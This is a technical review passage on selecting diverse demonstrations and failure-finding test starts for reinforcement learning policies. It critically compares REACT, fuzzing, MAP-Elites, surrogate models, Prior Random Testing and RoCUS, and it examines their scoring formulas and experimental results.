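The differences that matter in a set of demonstrations are the ones people see. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people for judgements and learned a descriptor that agrees with them. It matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone, and it works with any distance measure. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) suggests checking whether there are enough judgements by testing how well the learned measure predicts held-out ones. Higher accuracy on these correlated with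 better final results. Learning from human judgements seems the most promising way to fix REACT, but it takes human labour for each new task, and Altmann and colleagues wanted a method that needs no adapting.

### What certainty measures

Certainty is an average over the whole run, so it hides brief hesitation. If the policy gives its action a probability of 0.99 in 15 steps and 0.40 in one, the average is still 0.95. The lowest probability in the run would be a better way to detect such hesitation.

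For a nearly deterministic policy, certainty has little effect on the score. If every run has a certainty between 0.97 and 1, certainty can add at most 0.03 to a score.

Low certainty may also be harmless. From B's start there are 495 shortest paths to the goal, because the agent can make its eight moves right and four moves down in any order. A policy that splits its probability between "right" and "down" is choosing between equally good moves. A's start allows only one shortest path, so low certainty there would be more likely to indicate a problem.

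Another limitation is that the formula uses only the action the policy took. Suppose there are four actions and the one taken had a probability of 0.5. The other half may all belong to one rival action or be spread over three. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, take all the actions into account by using the normalized entropy

$$J=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s)\log\pi(a_i\mid s),$$

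and define confidence as $1-2J$, which runs from −1 when all $n$ actions are equally likely to 1 when one is certain. With a single rival the confidence is 0, and with three equal rivals it is about −0.79. Entropy doesn't help with a nearly deterministic policy, whose confidence is close to 1 everywhere.

Continuous actions need more care because $\pi(a\mid s)$ is then a density, which can exceed 1. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre is

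$$\frac{1}{0.1\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 3.99.$$

If an action consists of three independent forces, each with this spread, the product of their densities is about 63. The diversity measures never exceed 1, so certainty would determine almost every score. Measuring the forces in different units would also change this product. In 2024, Altmann and colleagues adapted local diversity to continuous spaces but gave no adapted formula for certainty.

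Dividing the density by its peak value would keep it between 0 and 1, but the result would measure how typical the drawn action was, not how decisive the policy is. If the program always takes the action at the centre of the curve, the result is always 1. A measure based on the width of the curve avoids this problem. Sequeira and Gervasio use an entropy-based coefficient of dispersion for continuous actions.

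### Adding the parts together

Altmann and colleagues don't weight the parts because they define each one on a normalized scale, and they report that preliminary studies supported this choice. Even on a common scale, however, parts that vary more between real runs have more influence. For example, B and C differ by 0.099 in local diversity and 0.23 in certainty, so certainty accounts for 84% of the sum of squared differences under the square root.

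The imbalance grows with the size of the board. On an $n$-by-$n$ board, the longest direct run visits $2n-1$ of the $n^2$ cells. That is 21% of the cells on a nine-by-nine board but 2% on a 99-by-99 board, so differences in local diversity between direct runs nearly vanish on the larger board. Certainty doesn't shrink this way, and neither does global diversity, which is measured against the width of the board.

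The formula also computes the nearest neighbour twice, once by route and once by local diversity and certainty, and the two neighbours may be different trajectories. A run can therefore score low because one neighbour took a similar route and another had a similar certainty, even if it closely resembles neither overall. Adding up all the differences from each neighbour before taking the smallest total would prevent this.

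In the final sets of ten from the flat board, Altmann and colleagues found that trajectories with lower global diversity stood out more in local diversity and certainty. They take this as a reason to keep both terms. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting by a sum tends to produce it anyway. A trajectory that is low on one term is kept only if it is high on the other. Trajectories from random starts would be a better test, since they have not yet been selected by score. The analyst could also use them to set the weights, by dividing each part of the score by its standard deviation across those trajectories.

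## Searching for the starting states

The joint fitness can only rank recorded trajectories, so the analyst still has to decide where to start the policy next. REACT uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose these starting states.

### One round of REACT's search

The search begins with a population of ten random bit strings, each encoding a starting position. REACT runs the policy once from each position and scores every trajectory against those already in the set. On the flat board, the chance that at least two of the ten positions are the same is about 44%. If the policy is deterministic, the second copy scores zero and soon drops out.

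Each round, or generation, adds new starts by crossover and mutation. For crossover, REACT picks parents by tournament selection, which draws a few starts at random and takes the one with the highest score. High-scoring starts therefore have more offspring, but low-scoring ones can still be picked. In tournaments of two, for example, the best of ten starts wins 19% of the time and the worst 1%, assuming the same start can be drawn twice.

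Single-point crossover cuts both parents' strings at the same random place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Suppose one parent is 100101 010110, which puts the agent in column 5, row 3, and the other is 001010 111001, which puts it in column 1, row 8. A cut in the middle gives a child in column 5, row 8. A cut after the third bit gives 100010 111001, which is column 4, row 8. The child always takes its column from the first parent, its row from the second, or both.

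Mutation copies a randomly chosen start and flips one random bit, leaving the original in the population. On the flat board, about 35% of flips leave the agent in the same cell, because several strings encode each cell. With a deterministic policy, those runs are wasted. The other flips change either the row or the column but not both, so every new start shares a row or a column with an existing one. The search can still reach any cell over several rounds.

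REACT then runs the policy from the new starts, scores them one after another, and keeps the ten highest-scoring starts, old and new. It deletes the trajectories of the starts it drops, so later starts only have to differ from the ones it kept. But the published algorithm keeps no record of dropped starts, so it may find and run the same one again in a later round.

Each start gets only one run, so if the policy samples its actions, the last ten starts are worth rerunning a few times before anyone is shown them.

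### Why ten starts and forty rounds

The population is also the demonstration set, so its size depends partly on how many runs a person will watch. Altmann and colleagues considered using a larger population and showing only its ten best members. They ran the search four times at each population size and counted the new starts that survived at least one round. With larger populations, new starts kept surviving until later in the search, but fewer of them reached the top ten. The top ten stopped changing sooner and were, if anything, slightly less varied.

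They give two reasons. Starts survive more easily in a large population, so more low-scoring ones remain. A new start also has to differ from more existing ones.

The small board is probably a third reason. Fifty random starts would cover about 37 of its 81 cells before evolution began, which leaves little to discover. The result may therefore not hold in larger spaces. The team itself used a population of 30 for the robot arm in 2024.

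With ten starting states, the search typically converged within 20 rounds, after which it added few new ones. Altmann and colleagues limited the search to 40 rounds to be safe.

They also tried five combinations of crossover and mutation rates. Crossover makes more use of starts that already score well, while mutation explores new ones. With high mutation and low crossover, returns varied more than with random starts, but trajectory lengths hardly did. They chose 0.75 for crossover and 0.5 for mutation as a compromise. In the formulas that Altmann and colleagues gave in 2024, the numbers of children and mutants are these shares of the population, rounded up, so a population of ten produces eight children and five mutants in each round.

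### What the search costs

The search runs the policy from ten starts, then from thirteen more in each of 40 rounds, for a total of 530 runs. The flat board has only 81 starting cells, so at least 449 of those runs repeat an earlier start. Running the policy once from every cell would take at most 8,100 steps, while the search can take up to 53,000 steps, more than the 35,000 used to train the agent.

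After recording all 81 trajectories, the analyst still has to choose ten. There are about 1.9 trillion possible sets of ten, too many to compare, but a simple procedure gives a good one. The analyst calculates the 3,240 distances between pairs of trajectories, starts with any trajectory, and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. This requires no further runs. The recorded trajectories also give the analyst a complete map of the cells from which the agent fails, which the evolutionary search doesn't provide.

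Exhaustive testing remains feasible for longer than one might expect. If the target can move too, the board has 6,480 starts, and running them all takes at most 648,000 steps. The team's 2024 search for the robot arm used far more:

| Task | Possible starts | Runs in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Flat board | 81 | 530 |
| Robot arm, 2025 (gripper moves) | 134 million | 530 |
| Robot arm, 2024 (gripper and target move) | 18 million billion | 38,030 |

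Each run of the arm lasts 50 steps, so the 2024 search took 1.9 million steps for each policy. The least trained of the three policies had learned from only 100,000 steps.

Evolutionary search can help in spaces like the arm's, which have too many starting states to run them all. But it works only if altering a good start is more likely to produce another good one than drawing a start at random. That may not be true if the policy is chaotic, or if flipping one bit moves the gripper across half its range.

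The REACT experiments can't show whether evolution helps, because their random baseline is the first population. REACT has 530 runs to choose from, while the baseline has ten and no selection, so any advantage could come from evolution or just from having more runs. A fairer test would draw 530 random starts and pick ten of them with the same score. On the flat board, this would be almost the same as testing every cell, since 530 random draws miss only about 0.1 cells on average.

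### Fuzzing, and a replication that changed the result

Most related searches come from software testing and look for failures. Fuzzing feeds a program random inputs, keeps the interesting ones and mutates them. Pang and colleagues applied it to trained policies in 2022 with a tool called MDPFuzz, which treats the starting state as the input.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe how it works. MDPFuzz first measures the sensitivity of each start, which is the change in total reward after a small random shift:

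$$e(s_0)=\lvert r(s_0)-r(s_0+\Delta)\rvert.$$

MDPFuzz picks starts for mutation in proportion to their sensitivity, so it picks a start with a sensitivity of 30 three times as often as one with 10. If a mutated start makes the policy fail, MDPFuzz records it. Otherwise, it keeps the start for further mutation if the policy earned less reward from it than from its parent or went through an unfamiliar sequence of states. To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz fits two statistical models to the states visited so far.

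Pang and colleagues reported that this second criterion, coverage, helped find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the code. In one task, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode went on, so the pool ended up full of final states. In another task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. After repairs, a simpler fuzzer without coverage found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

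They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests for each method. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks and tied it on the seventh. The simpler one always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 33% more in a driving simulator and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In most tasks, calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time.

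The tie was in Lunar Lander, where a policy has to land a small spacecraft and the starting state sets the initial push on the craft. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested 4 million evenly spaced pushes, and the policy failed on about 0.5% of them. The failures were clustered, which should help a method that searches near earlier finds, but neither fuzzer exploited the clustering.

Fuzzers can also find the same kind of failure repeatedly. In the driving simulator and a navigation task with several agents, the failures found by random testing were widely spread, while those found by the fuzzers were concentrated in particular clusters. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot of data with up to 406 dimensions, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, ten demonstrations from a fuzzer could all show versions of the same crash.

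Some searches build whole episodes rather than mutating only the starting state. Zolfagharian and colleagues use a genetic algorithm whose individuals are episodes made of states and actions. They begin with recorded data and recombine episodes without running the policy, which reduces the simulation needed. But the search can produce episodes the policy would never follow, so the results must be checked against the real policy, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) note in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*.

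Tappler and colleagues start by solving the task with a depth-first search, which follows one line of action as far as it can and backs up when it gets stuck. From the states it visits, they select "boundary states", where a policy may make an unsafe decision. On a board with holes, these would be cells next to a hole. This method is attractive because the analyst can see what each starting state tests. However, the initial search may take a lot of computation and may not find any boundary states.

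### Looking for different kinds of failure

Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures instead of as many as possible. They use quality diversity, which fills an archive with solutions that behave differently. Researchers normally use it to find many different policies for one task, but Mazouni and colleagues keep the policy fixed and fill the archive with starting states.

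Their main algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts runs by two measurements of behaviour into a grid of 50 by 50 bins. For Lunar Lander, the measurements are where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling when it does. The first 1,000 starts are random. After that, the algorithm mutates starts already in the grid, runs the policy from each new start, and stores the start if its bin is empty or if it earned less reward than the bin's occupant. Starts compete only within their own bin, rather than in a single ranking as in REACT, so a start that produces an unusual kind of run can't be replaced by one that produces a different kind.

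They compared MAP-Elites with MDPFuzz and with Novelty Search, which searches for new behaviour without using reward. Besides Lunar Lander, the tasks were Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles, and Taxi, in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger on an 18-by-13 map. They ran each method for 5,000 tests per task and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the number of failures relative to random testing.

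| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Its results also depended less on the choice of behaviour measurements. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of measurements for the walker, MAP-Elites always found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found between about 20% fewer and 90% more.

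The evidence that MAP-Elites finds more varied failures is weaker. It filled 189% more bins with failures than random testing did on Lunar Lander, but there was no significant difference on the other two tasks. Even on Lunar Lander, its failures ended in more similar states than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that this is because the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. Whether those count as different failures depends on whether the analyst chooses to measure the landing or the crash.

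The Taxi result is also less certain than it looks, because the same research group reported the opposite ranking in another paper from the same year. In that paper, the replication study, MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing on an 18-by-13 Taxi map, also with 5,000 tests. Differences in the implementation or the trained agent presumably explain the reversal, and a small lead for any of these methods deserves little weight.

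An analyst could adapt MAP-Elites to show what a policy normally does by having each bin keep the start most likely to occur in use, instead of the one with the lowest reward. The archive would then hold a typical example of every kind of behaviour found, successful or not, and the analyst could pick ten bins that lie far apart.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects, from the output of any policy-testing method, the cases that are hard for policies in general, so that developers can use them to test new agents. These starts are useful for comparing policies, but someone trying to understand one policy may learn more from starts where it fails and others succeed, as in Lan and colleagues' relay test.

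### Predicting failures without running the policy

A simulator run can take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, REACT's 530 runs would take nearly four and a half hours. A surrogate model saves time by predicting which starts will lead to failure, so the analyst runs the policy only from the most likely ones.

A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples for training a failure predictor, but it failed more often during training. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the agent's training history, then tested the starting states it rated most dangerous first. Indago, introduced in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning agents with surrogate models* (2024), trains a classifier on the same kind of record and searches for starting states with a high predicted chance of failure. It found 50% more failures than earlier techniques, and those failures were on average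 78% more diverse.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamTest* that these records go out of date. When they reran the finished version of a car-parking agent from starting states in its training log, more than half of the recorded failures had become successes. A tester who relied on the old labels would have greatly overestimated how often the agent fails.

The surrogate DreamTest learns from each step of the log, whereas Indago uses only the start and the outcome. DreamTest trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, including what the agent will do. Given a new start, it uses this model to simulate several complete episodes. At each step of an episode, it multiplies the predicted chance that the episode ends there by the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. It adds up these products over the episode and averages the totals across episodes.

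Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 real simulator runs and counted failures that were not already in the log. On the parking task, random testing found 0.5 on average and MDPFuzz did no better. The best combination of search and older surrogate found 11.2, and DreamTest's best found 14.5. DreamTest also found more failures on a driving task, 12.2 to 6.8. It found 21.5 to 17.6 on a task where a humanoid has to stay upright, but that difference was not statistically significant.

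The surrogates make a large difference when each run takes a lot of computation. In the parking task, about 29% of DreamTest's suggestions were new failures, compared with 1% of random starts. However, a failure counted as new if any number describing the start differed in the fourth decimal place, so a search could score well by finding tiny variations on one known failure. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the runs unfolded. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 40, and DreamTest covered the most groups in almost every case.

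*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds entropy as a measure of how evenly the failures are spread across such groups. Entropy can distinguish test sets that have the same number of groups. Ten failures split evenly between two groups have an entropy of 1 bit, while a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The searches that the paper evaluates are multi-objective, treating danger and diversity as separate goals. They keep a start unless another start matches or beats it on every goal. REACT instead adds its measures together, so a start that is exceptional on one measure can lose to a start that is fairly good on all of them.

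REACT's grid agents trained from a single starting state, so their training logs contain no other starts for a surrogate to learn from. The analyst would first have to run the finished policy from many starting states and train the surrogate on the results.

### When the agent hardly ever fails

Fuzzers and MAP-Elites look for starting states that earn less reward, on the assumption that these are closer to failure. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) show in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward doesn't always measure how close a run came to failure. In Cart Pole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart for 500 steps and gets one point per step. Every success earns 500 points, even if the pole nearly fell, so the search can't use reward to tell which successful starts were closer to failure.

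Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, uses no results from earlier runs. A person identifies which starts make the task hardest, and the method tries those first while spreading its tests evenly over the whole range. For Cart Pole, the hardest starts are at the edges of the allowed range, where the pole leans most and moves fastest.

With one variable, the method spreads out its tests by choosing values far from those already tried. Suppose earlier tests used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The widest gap between neighbours runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and its midpoint is 0.2 from the nearest test. The edge at 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next value is at or near 1. This rule automatically gives priority to the edges of the scale. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the hardest starts are in the middle of the range, so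 the method rearranges the scale to test the middle first.

Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed in fewer than 0.25% of random starts. They repeated each search 20 times and counted the tests needed to find the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
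| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

On Cart Pole, the two methods that rely on reward did much worse than random testing. They did better on Mountain Car, where reward depends on how long the car takes and so gives some indication that a start is difficult. MDPFuzz's figure of 96 overstates its performance, however, because it evidently excludes the 2,000 runs that the researchers gave the method beforehand. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because chance alone makes an average over 20 random searches uncertain by about 22%. MDPFuzz and random testing are therefore indistinguishable on Lunar Lander.

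Lin and colleagues also trained other agents to check that the failures in the three simpler tasks were avoidable. Their method looks like a good first choice for reliable agents because it takes little computation, but it depends on a person judging correctly what is hard. Agents sometimes manage a difficult start and fail at an easier one, so the method keeps spreading its tests across the possible starts. Lin and colleagues mapped the failures and found some in solid blocks and others at isolated points. Knowing what is hard helps to find the blocks, but only testing the starts evenly helps to find the isolated points.

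### Typical examples of a named behaviour

An analyst may want to understand behaviour other than failure, such as why a robot sometimes moves jerkily. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most extreme example is often the wrong one to show. A self-driving car may swerve worst when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, but this is of little use to someone testing a car for New York City. That person would learn more from knowing that the car swerves a little at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards it.

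RoCUS looks for starts that are likely to occur and also produce the chosen behaviour. If $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of a start in use, $b(\tau)$ measures the behaviour in a trajectory and $b^*$ is the target value, it draws starts and trajectories with probability

$$P(s_0,\tau\mid b^*)\;\propto\; \rho_0(s_0)\,P(\tau\mid s_0)\,L\big(b(\tau),b^*\big).$$

The factor $L$ follows a bell curve that peaks when the behaviour matches the target. Suppose 10% of episodes begin with a pedestrian nearby and the resulting swerve gives $L=0.2$, while 0.1% begin with a farm animal and give $L=1$. Multiplying each frequency by its $L$ gives 0.02 and 0.001, so pedestrians appear in the sample 20 times as often as farm animals.

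RoCUS draws the sample with a random walk through the possible starts. At each step, it proposes a small change, runs the controller and calculates the product for the new start. If the product is higher, the walk moves there. If it is a quarter as high, the walk moves there with a probability of one in four and otherwise stays put. This rule assumes that a change and its reverse are equally likely proposals. A few thousand samples are usually enough. For behaviour with no natural target, such as the most jerky motion possible, a second version of the formula gives more weight to high values.

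Zhou and colleagues used RoCUS on controllers for navigation and for a robot arm reaching under a divided table. They looked for arrangements of obstacles in which each navigation controller kept close to a straight line. One controller, trained by imitation, mostly passed obstacles on the left. Its network had no built-in bias toward either side, so the bias must have come from the training. For the arm, they found that all the targets were on the left in the most successful runs of a hand-designed controller. They changed the controller to keep farther from the divider, and it then reached targets on the right much more reliably.

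The RoCUS paper also compares its method with running a controller many times and keeping a small, fixed number of the most extreme cases. As the number of runs grew, the kept cases became more alike, because they all came from near the single most extreme situation. Keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, such as the top tenth, avoids most of this problem, and for common behaviours it is simpler than RoCUS's random walk. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, plain sampling needs about 1,000 runs per example, so RoCUS is much more useful there.

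### Choosing a search

If there are few enough starting states to run them all, the analyst should run them all. Otherwise, the best search depends on whether the viewer needs a fair picture of the policy or a list of its failures.

A natural way to give a fair picture of the agent's behaviour is to draw several hundred starting states at the frequencies expected in use, group similar trajectories, and show one from each group with the group's share of runs. A viewer might learn that 86% of runs go straight to the target, 10% take a detour and 4% stall. REACT's search is less suitable for this because its score favours runs that differ from the rest, however rare their starting states are. It works well for adding unusual runs to the set, as does MAP-Elites when the analyst can name two measurements that matter. RoCUS is better if the viewer has asked about one particular behaviour.

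A surrogate is a sensible choice for finding failures if the agent trained from varied starts and the log still exists. Without a log, a simple fuzzer or MAP-Elites is worth trying when reward falls gradually as the agent gets into difficulty. If every success earns the same reward, the analyst should begin with the starts that look hardest and then widen the search. With any of these methods, grouping the failures by trajectory before choosing which to show prevents all the examples from showing the same fault.

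The searches for failures can't show how often the agent fails, because they focus on starting states where failure is likely. To estimate the failure rate, the analyst needs a separate random sample of ordinary starts. If the agent succeeds in all 300 runs from such a sample, the analyst can be 95% confident that its failure rate on ordinary starts is below 1%.

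## What the experiments found and what their scores measure

Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on two small boards and a simulated robot arm. They judged its demonstration sets mainly by a fidelity score, which measures how much the returns within a set differ. REACT scored better than random starts on both boards and on a barely trained arm policy, but somewhat worse on two better-trained arm policies. However, a wide spread of returns doesn't necessarily make a good demonstration set, and the published formula for the score also has problems.

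### Tasks, policies and baselines

FlatGrid11 is the flat board with 81 free cells. HoleyGrid11 adds holes, and stepping into one ends the episode with a reward of −50. Altmann and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the holey board for 150,000 steps, always with the same layout, and again stopped training when the agent had only just learned to succeed. From the starting position used in training, this agent reaches the target in 14 moves and scores 36 points.

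In FetchReach, the policy moves a robot arm's gripper to a target by choosing a three-dimensional force at each step. Every episode lasts 50 steps, and the policy loses one point for each step the gripper is more than 0.05 units from the target. A policy that arrives in two steps and stays there scores about −2, while one that never arrives scores −50. During training, the gripper starts at the centre and the target is placed randomly in a surrounding cube 0.3 units wide. The 2025 study compares SAC policies after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. The 50,000-step policy mostly fails, and the 150,000-step policy is fully trained.

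The experiments compare REACT with the training start, random starts, and versions of REACT that lack some of its parts. The 2025 study also includes a search that tries to maximise the fidelity score directly instead of REACT's joint fitness.

In 2024, the team repeated each grid search with ten random seeds but used only one trained policy per board. The repetitions show how much chance affects the search, but not whether another agent trained the same way would give similar results.

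### The fidelity results

A demonstration set has a high fidelity score if its returns are widely spread around their average, and a score near zero if every run earns about the same. Altmann and colleagues summarise the scores from repeated searches with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, so one extreme score has little effect on the result.

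| Policy | REACT | Search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatGrid11 | 0.744 | 0.255 | 0.355 |
| HoleyGrid11 | 2.130 | 0.291 | 1.486 |
| FetchReach, 50,000 steps | 0.842 | 0.336 | 0.106 |
| FetchReach, 100,000 steps | 1.373 | 2.487 | 1.681 |
| FetchReach, 150,000 steps | 0.137 | 0.249 | 0.173 |

REACT scores about twice as high as random starts on the flat board, 1.4 times as high on the board with holes, and eight times as high on the least trained arm policy. On the other two arm policies it scores about a fifth lower, although it selects from 530 runs and the random baseline has only ten.

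The eightfold gain exaggerates the improvement because the random score there is close to zero, so a modest difference produces a large ratio. In absolute terms, REACT gained 0.74 on that policy, not much more than the 0.64 it gained on the holey board. The same caution applies to the gains of "up to 400%" that Altmann and colleagues reported in their 2024 conference abstract.

They conclude from the arm results that REACT is most useful for policies early in training, and that searching for fidelity works better on mature policies. The ranking in the table supports this, but all three scores at 150,000 steps are very low, which means no method found much variation there.

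On the boards, the complete method also scored significantly higher than the versions with parts removed. Because the score measures fidelity, this shows that the removed parts help spread the returns, but not whether they help a viewer. A 2024 analysis tracked the parts of the joint fitness on the flat board over 40 rounds of search. All of them rose, but they improved little in the last ten rounds. The total was bound to rise because the search keeps the ten highest scores and never revises old ones, so it is more informative that no single part accounted for the whole increase.

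### Failures and coverage on the boards

On the flat board, the agent trains from the corner farthest from the target, so any other start shortens the trip. In the 2024 study, random starts therefore gave higher returns than the training start, and most of those runs succeeded. REACT's sets of starts gave returns that were spread more evenly over the range. They included starts from which the agent never reached the target, and from some of these it stood still.

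The team's other measure, trajectory length, doesn't reveal these failures. Because Altmann and colleagues delete consecutive repeats, an agent that never moves has a trajectory one cell long, while one that starts beside the target and steps onto it has a trajectory of two, so one of the worst runs gets almost the same length as one of the best. REACT's trajectories were shorter than the training run's. The team presents this as a more compact picture of the policy, but acknowledges that deleting repeats contributed to the difference.

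On the holey board, the failed runs had returns slightly below −50. The agent loses 50 points for a fall and one for each step, so it must have fallen within a few steps of starting. The bad starts are evidently close to holes. Returns covered a narrower range than on the flat board, probably because an immediate fall loses about half as many points as standing still until time runs out, even though it is no milder a failure.

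REACT's demonstrations on the holey board pass through almost every free cell, while those from random starts mostly show direct routes. This coverage is valuable because, if the policy always takes the same action in a given cell, a run through that cell also shows what the agent would do if it started there. Ten runs that together pass through 70 different cells therefore show the outcome from 70 starts.

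The remaining cells still need checking, because the search may never have started the agent there. Altmann and colleagues assume that the agent behaves similarly in those cells, since the search would otherwise have added them to the set. A cell where the agent stands still is especially easy to overlook, because no run can pass through it on the way to another cell. Running the policy once from each remaining cell would show within seconds whether the assumption holds.

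They also call the holey-board policy robust "with a high certainty" because the middle half of the demonstrated returns lies above zero. But the demonstrations were selected for variety, so they can't show how often the policy fails.

### The robot arm in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 study compared arm policies at much later stages of training. These are their approximate results from the usual starting position:

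| Training steps | Return | Distance the gripper travels |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1.8 | 0.73 |
| 3 million | −1.7 | 0.12 |
| 5 million | −1.6 | 0.11 |

All three policies reach the target in about two steps, but they move the gripper very different distances. A random point in the training cube is on average 0.144 units from the centre, and the gripper may stop 0.05 units short of the target, so the shortest possible path averages about 0.09 units. The two longer-trained policies come close to this. The 100,000-step policy probably keeps moving the gripper around near the target, which carries no penalty as long as the gripper stays within 0.05 units.

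With random starts, the three policies showed no notable difference in return. With REACT's starts, policies that had trained longer had more varied returns and a lower median return. The search also found one run in which the 3-million-step policy did unusually badly. Altmann and colleagues think the most likely explanation is overfitting, meaning that further training improved the policy from its usual start but made it worse from others.

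That may be right, but REACT searched separately for each policy, so the three policies did not face the same starts. The search for the 5-million-step policy may have found harder ones, with the gripper and the target on opposite sides of the workspace. A fairer comparison would pool the 90 selected starts and run every policy from all of them. That would take 270 runs, compared with 38,030 in each of the original searches. With only one policy at each stage, the trend could also come from chance differences between training runs.

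The 2025 experiment differs too much to confirm or refute the trend. Its longest training run is 150,000 steps, compared with 5 million, its search is much smaller, and it varies only the gripper's position. The spread of its returns fell sharply between 100,000 and 150,000 steps. Both results could be correct if training first removes failures from unusual starts and, much later, creates new ones, but nobody has followed a single policy through the whole range of training steps.

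Keeping the target fixed also made the comparison with the training start useless. In the 2025 tests, the target appears to be exactly where the gripper starts during training, so a policy that does nothing from that start would earn the best possible return. Perfect performance from there does not show whether the policy can reach a target.

### What a spread of returns measures

Suppose a policy on the flat board either succeeds and earns about 40 points, or stands still and loses 100. If a share $p$ of the demonstrations are failures, the average distance of the returns from their mean is

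$$2p(1-p)\times 140,$$

where 140 is the difference between the two outcomes. For a set of ten demonstrations, this gives:

| Failures in the set | Spread of returns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 5 | 70 |
| 9 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 |

The spread is greatest when half the runs fail. A set of ten runs with one failure has the same spread as a set with nine, though the two would give a viewer opposite impressions of the policy. If the policy succeeds everywhere, the score is low however well the set is chosen, so ten varied successes would be scored as a poor demonstration even though they would show such a policy accurately.

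The arm results follow this pattern. With random starts, the score rises from 0.106 to 1.681 and then falls to 0.173 as training continues, as one would expect if the policy fails from almost every start at first, then from some, and finally from hardly any. The score seems to depend at least as much on how often the policy fails as on how well the set represents it.

This also helps explain why REACT did so well on the 50,000-step policy. If nearly every run fails, a set scores higher only if it includes successes, so REACT presumably found some of the few starts from which the arm reaches the target.

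Its lower scores on the other two policies may be due to geometry. All the paths end at the centre, so they are farthest apart when they start near different corners of the workspace. Those corners are about equally far from the target and may be about equally hard, which would make the returns similar. Random starts include points both near the target and far from it, so their returns may vary more.

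Even a perfect agent earns less when it starts farther from the target. Across all starting positions on the flat board, its returns would differ from their mean by about 3 points on average. Altmann and colleagues also report an optimality gap, which is how far the demonstrated returns fall short of the best possible. The gap removes the effect of distance if it is measured against the best return from the same start. For example, an agent that starts four moves from the target and takes ten earns 40 points when it could have earned 46, so its gap is 6. A perfect run from the corner has a gap of zero, even though it earns less.

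The score's main weakness is that the highest-scoring set of runs can show almost nothing of the routes the agent takes. To maximize the score, an analyst would run the policy from all 81 cells and pick the runs with the lowest and highest returns. If the agent stands still in at least five cells, the best set would be five standstills and five short walks from cells near the target. That set would score at least as high as any set REACT could find.

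### A formula that doesn't match its results

The 2025 paper's formula for fidelity has a further oddity. Its notation is ambiguous, but read literally it compares the returns with the mean of their absolute values, which ignores minus signs, instead of with their ordinary mean. For two runs of equal length, the difference is considerable:

| Returns of the two runs | Literal formula | Ordinary spread |
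|---|---|---|
| 34 and 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 34 and −50 | 50 | 42 |
| −50 and −50 | 100 | 0 |

In the middle row, the mean absolute return is 42. The success is 8 points from that mean and the failure is 92 points from it, so the average distance is 50. The two identical failures have a mean absolute return of 50, and each is 100 points from it. The literal formula therefore gives its highest score to a pair of runs that show a viewer the same failure twice.

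The published results don't fit a literal reading of the formula. In FetchReach no return is above zero, so the literal formula would give twice the average penalty, which doesn't measure spread. The 50,000-step policy mostly fails, so its random sets should score close to 100, but they score 0.106, the lowest value in the table. Altmann and colleagues therefore probably calculated something closer to ordinary spread and wrote the formula misleadingly.

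The team also seems to have used a different scale from the one in the printed formula. Even a perfect agent's returns on the flat board would have a spread of about 3 points, yet the random sets for their imperfect agent score 0.355. Anyone reusing the score should first check its definition in the team's code.

### Why the search for fidelity ended with less of it

On both boards, the search that aimed for high fidelity achieved lower fidelity than random starts. On the holey board, it reached only a fifth of the random score. The most likely explanation is that fidelity measures whole sets of starts and works poorly as a score for individual ones.

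In a set with nine successes at 40 points and one failure at −100, the mean is 26, so the failure is 126 points from the mean and each success only 14. If the search scores a start by this distance, the failing start wins most of its tournaments and has many offspring. Offspring that fail in the same way also get high scores, because failures are still rare when they join the set, and the search never updates those scores. After a few rounds the set may consist almost entirely of failures, which keep their high scores for being unusual even though there is almost no spread left among them.

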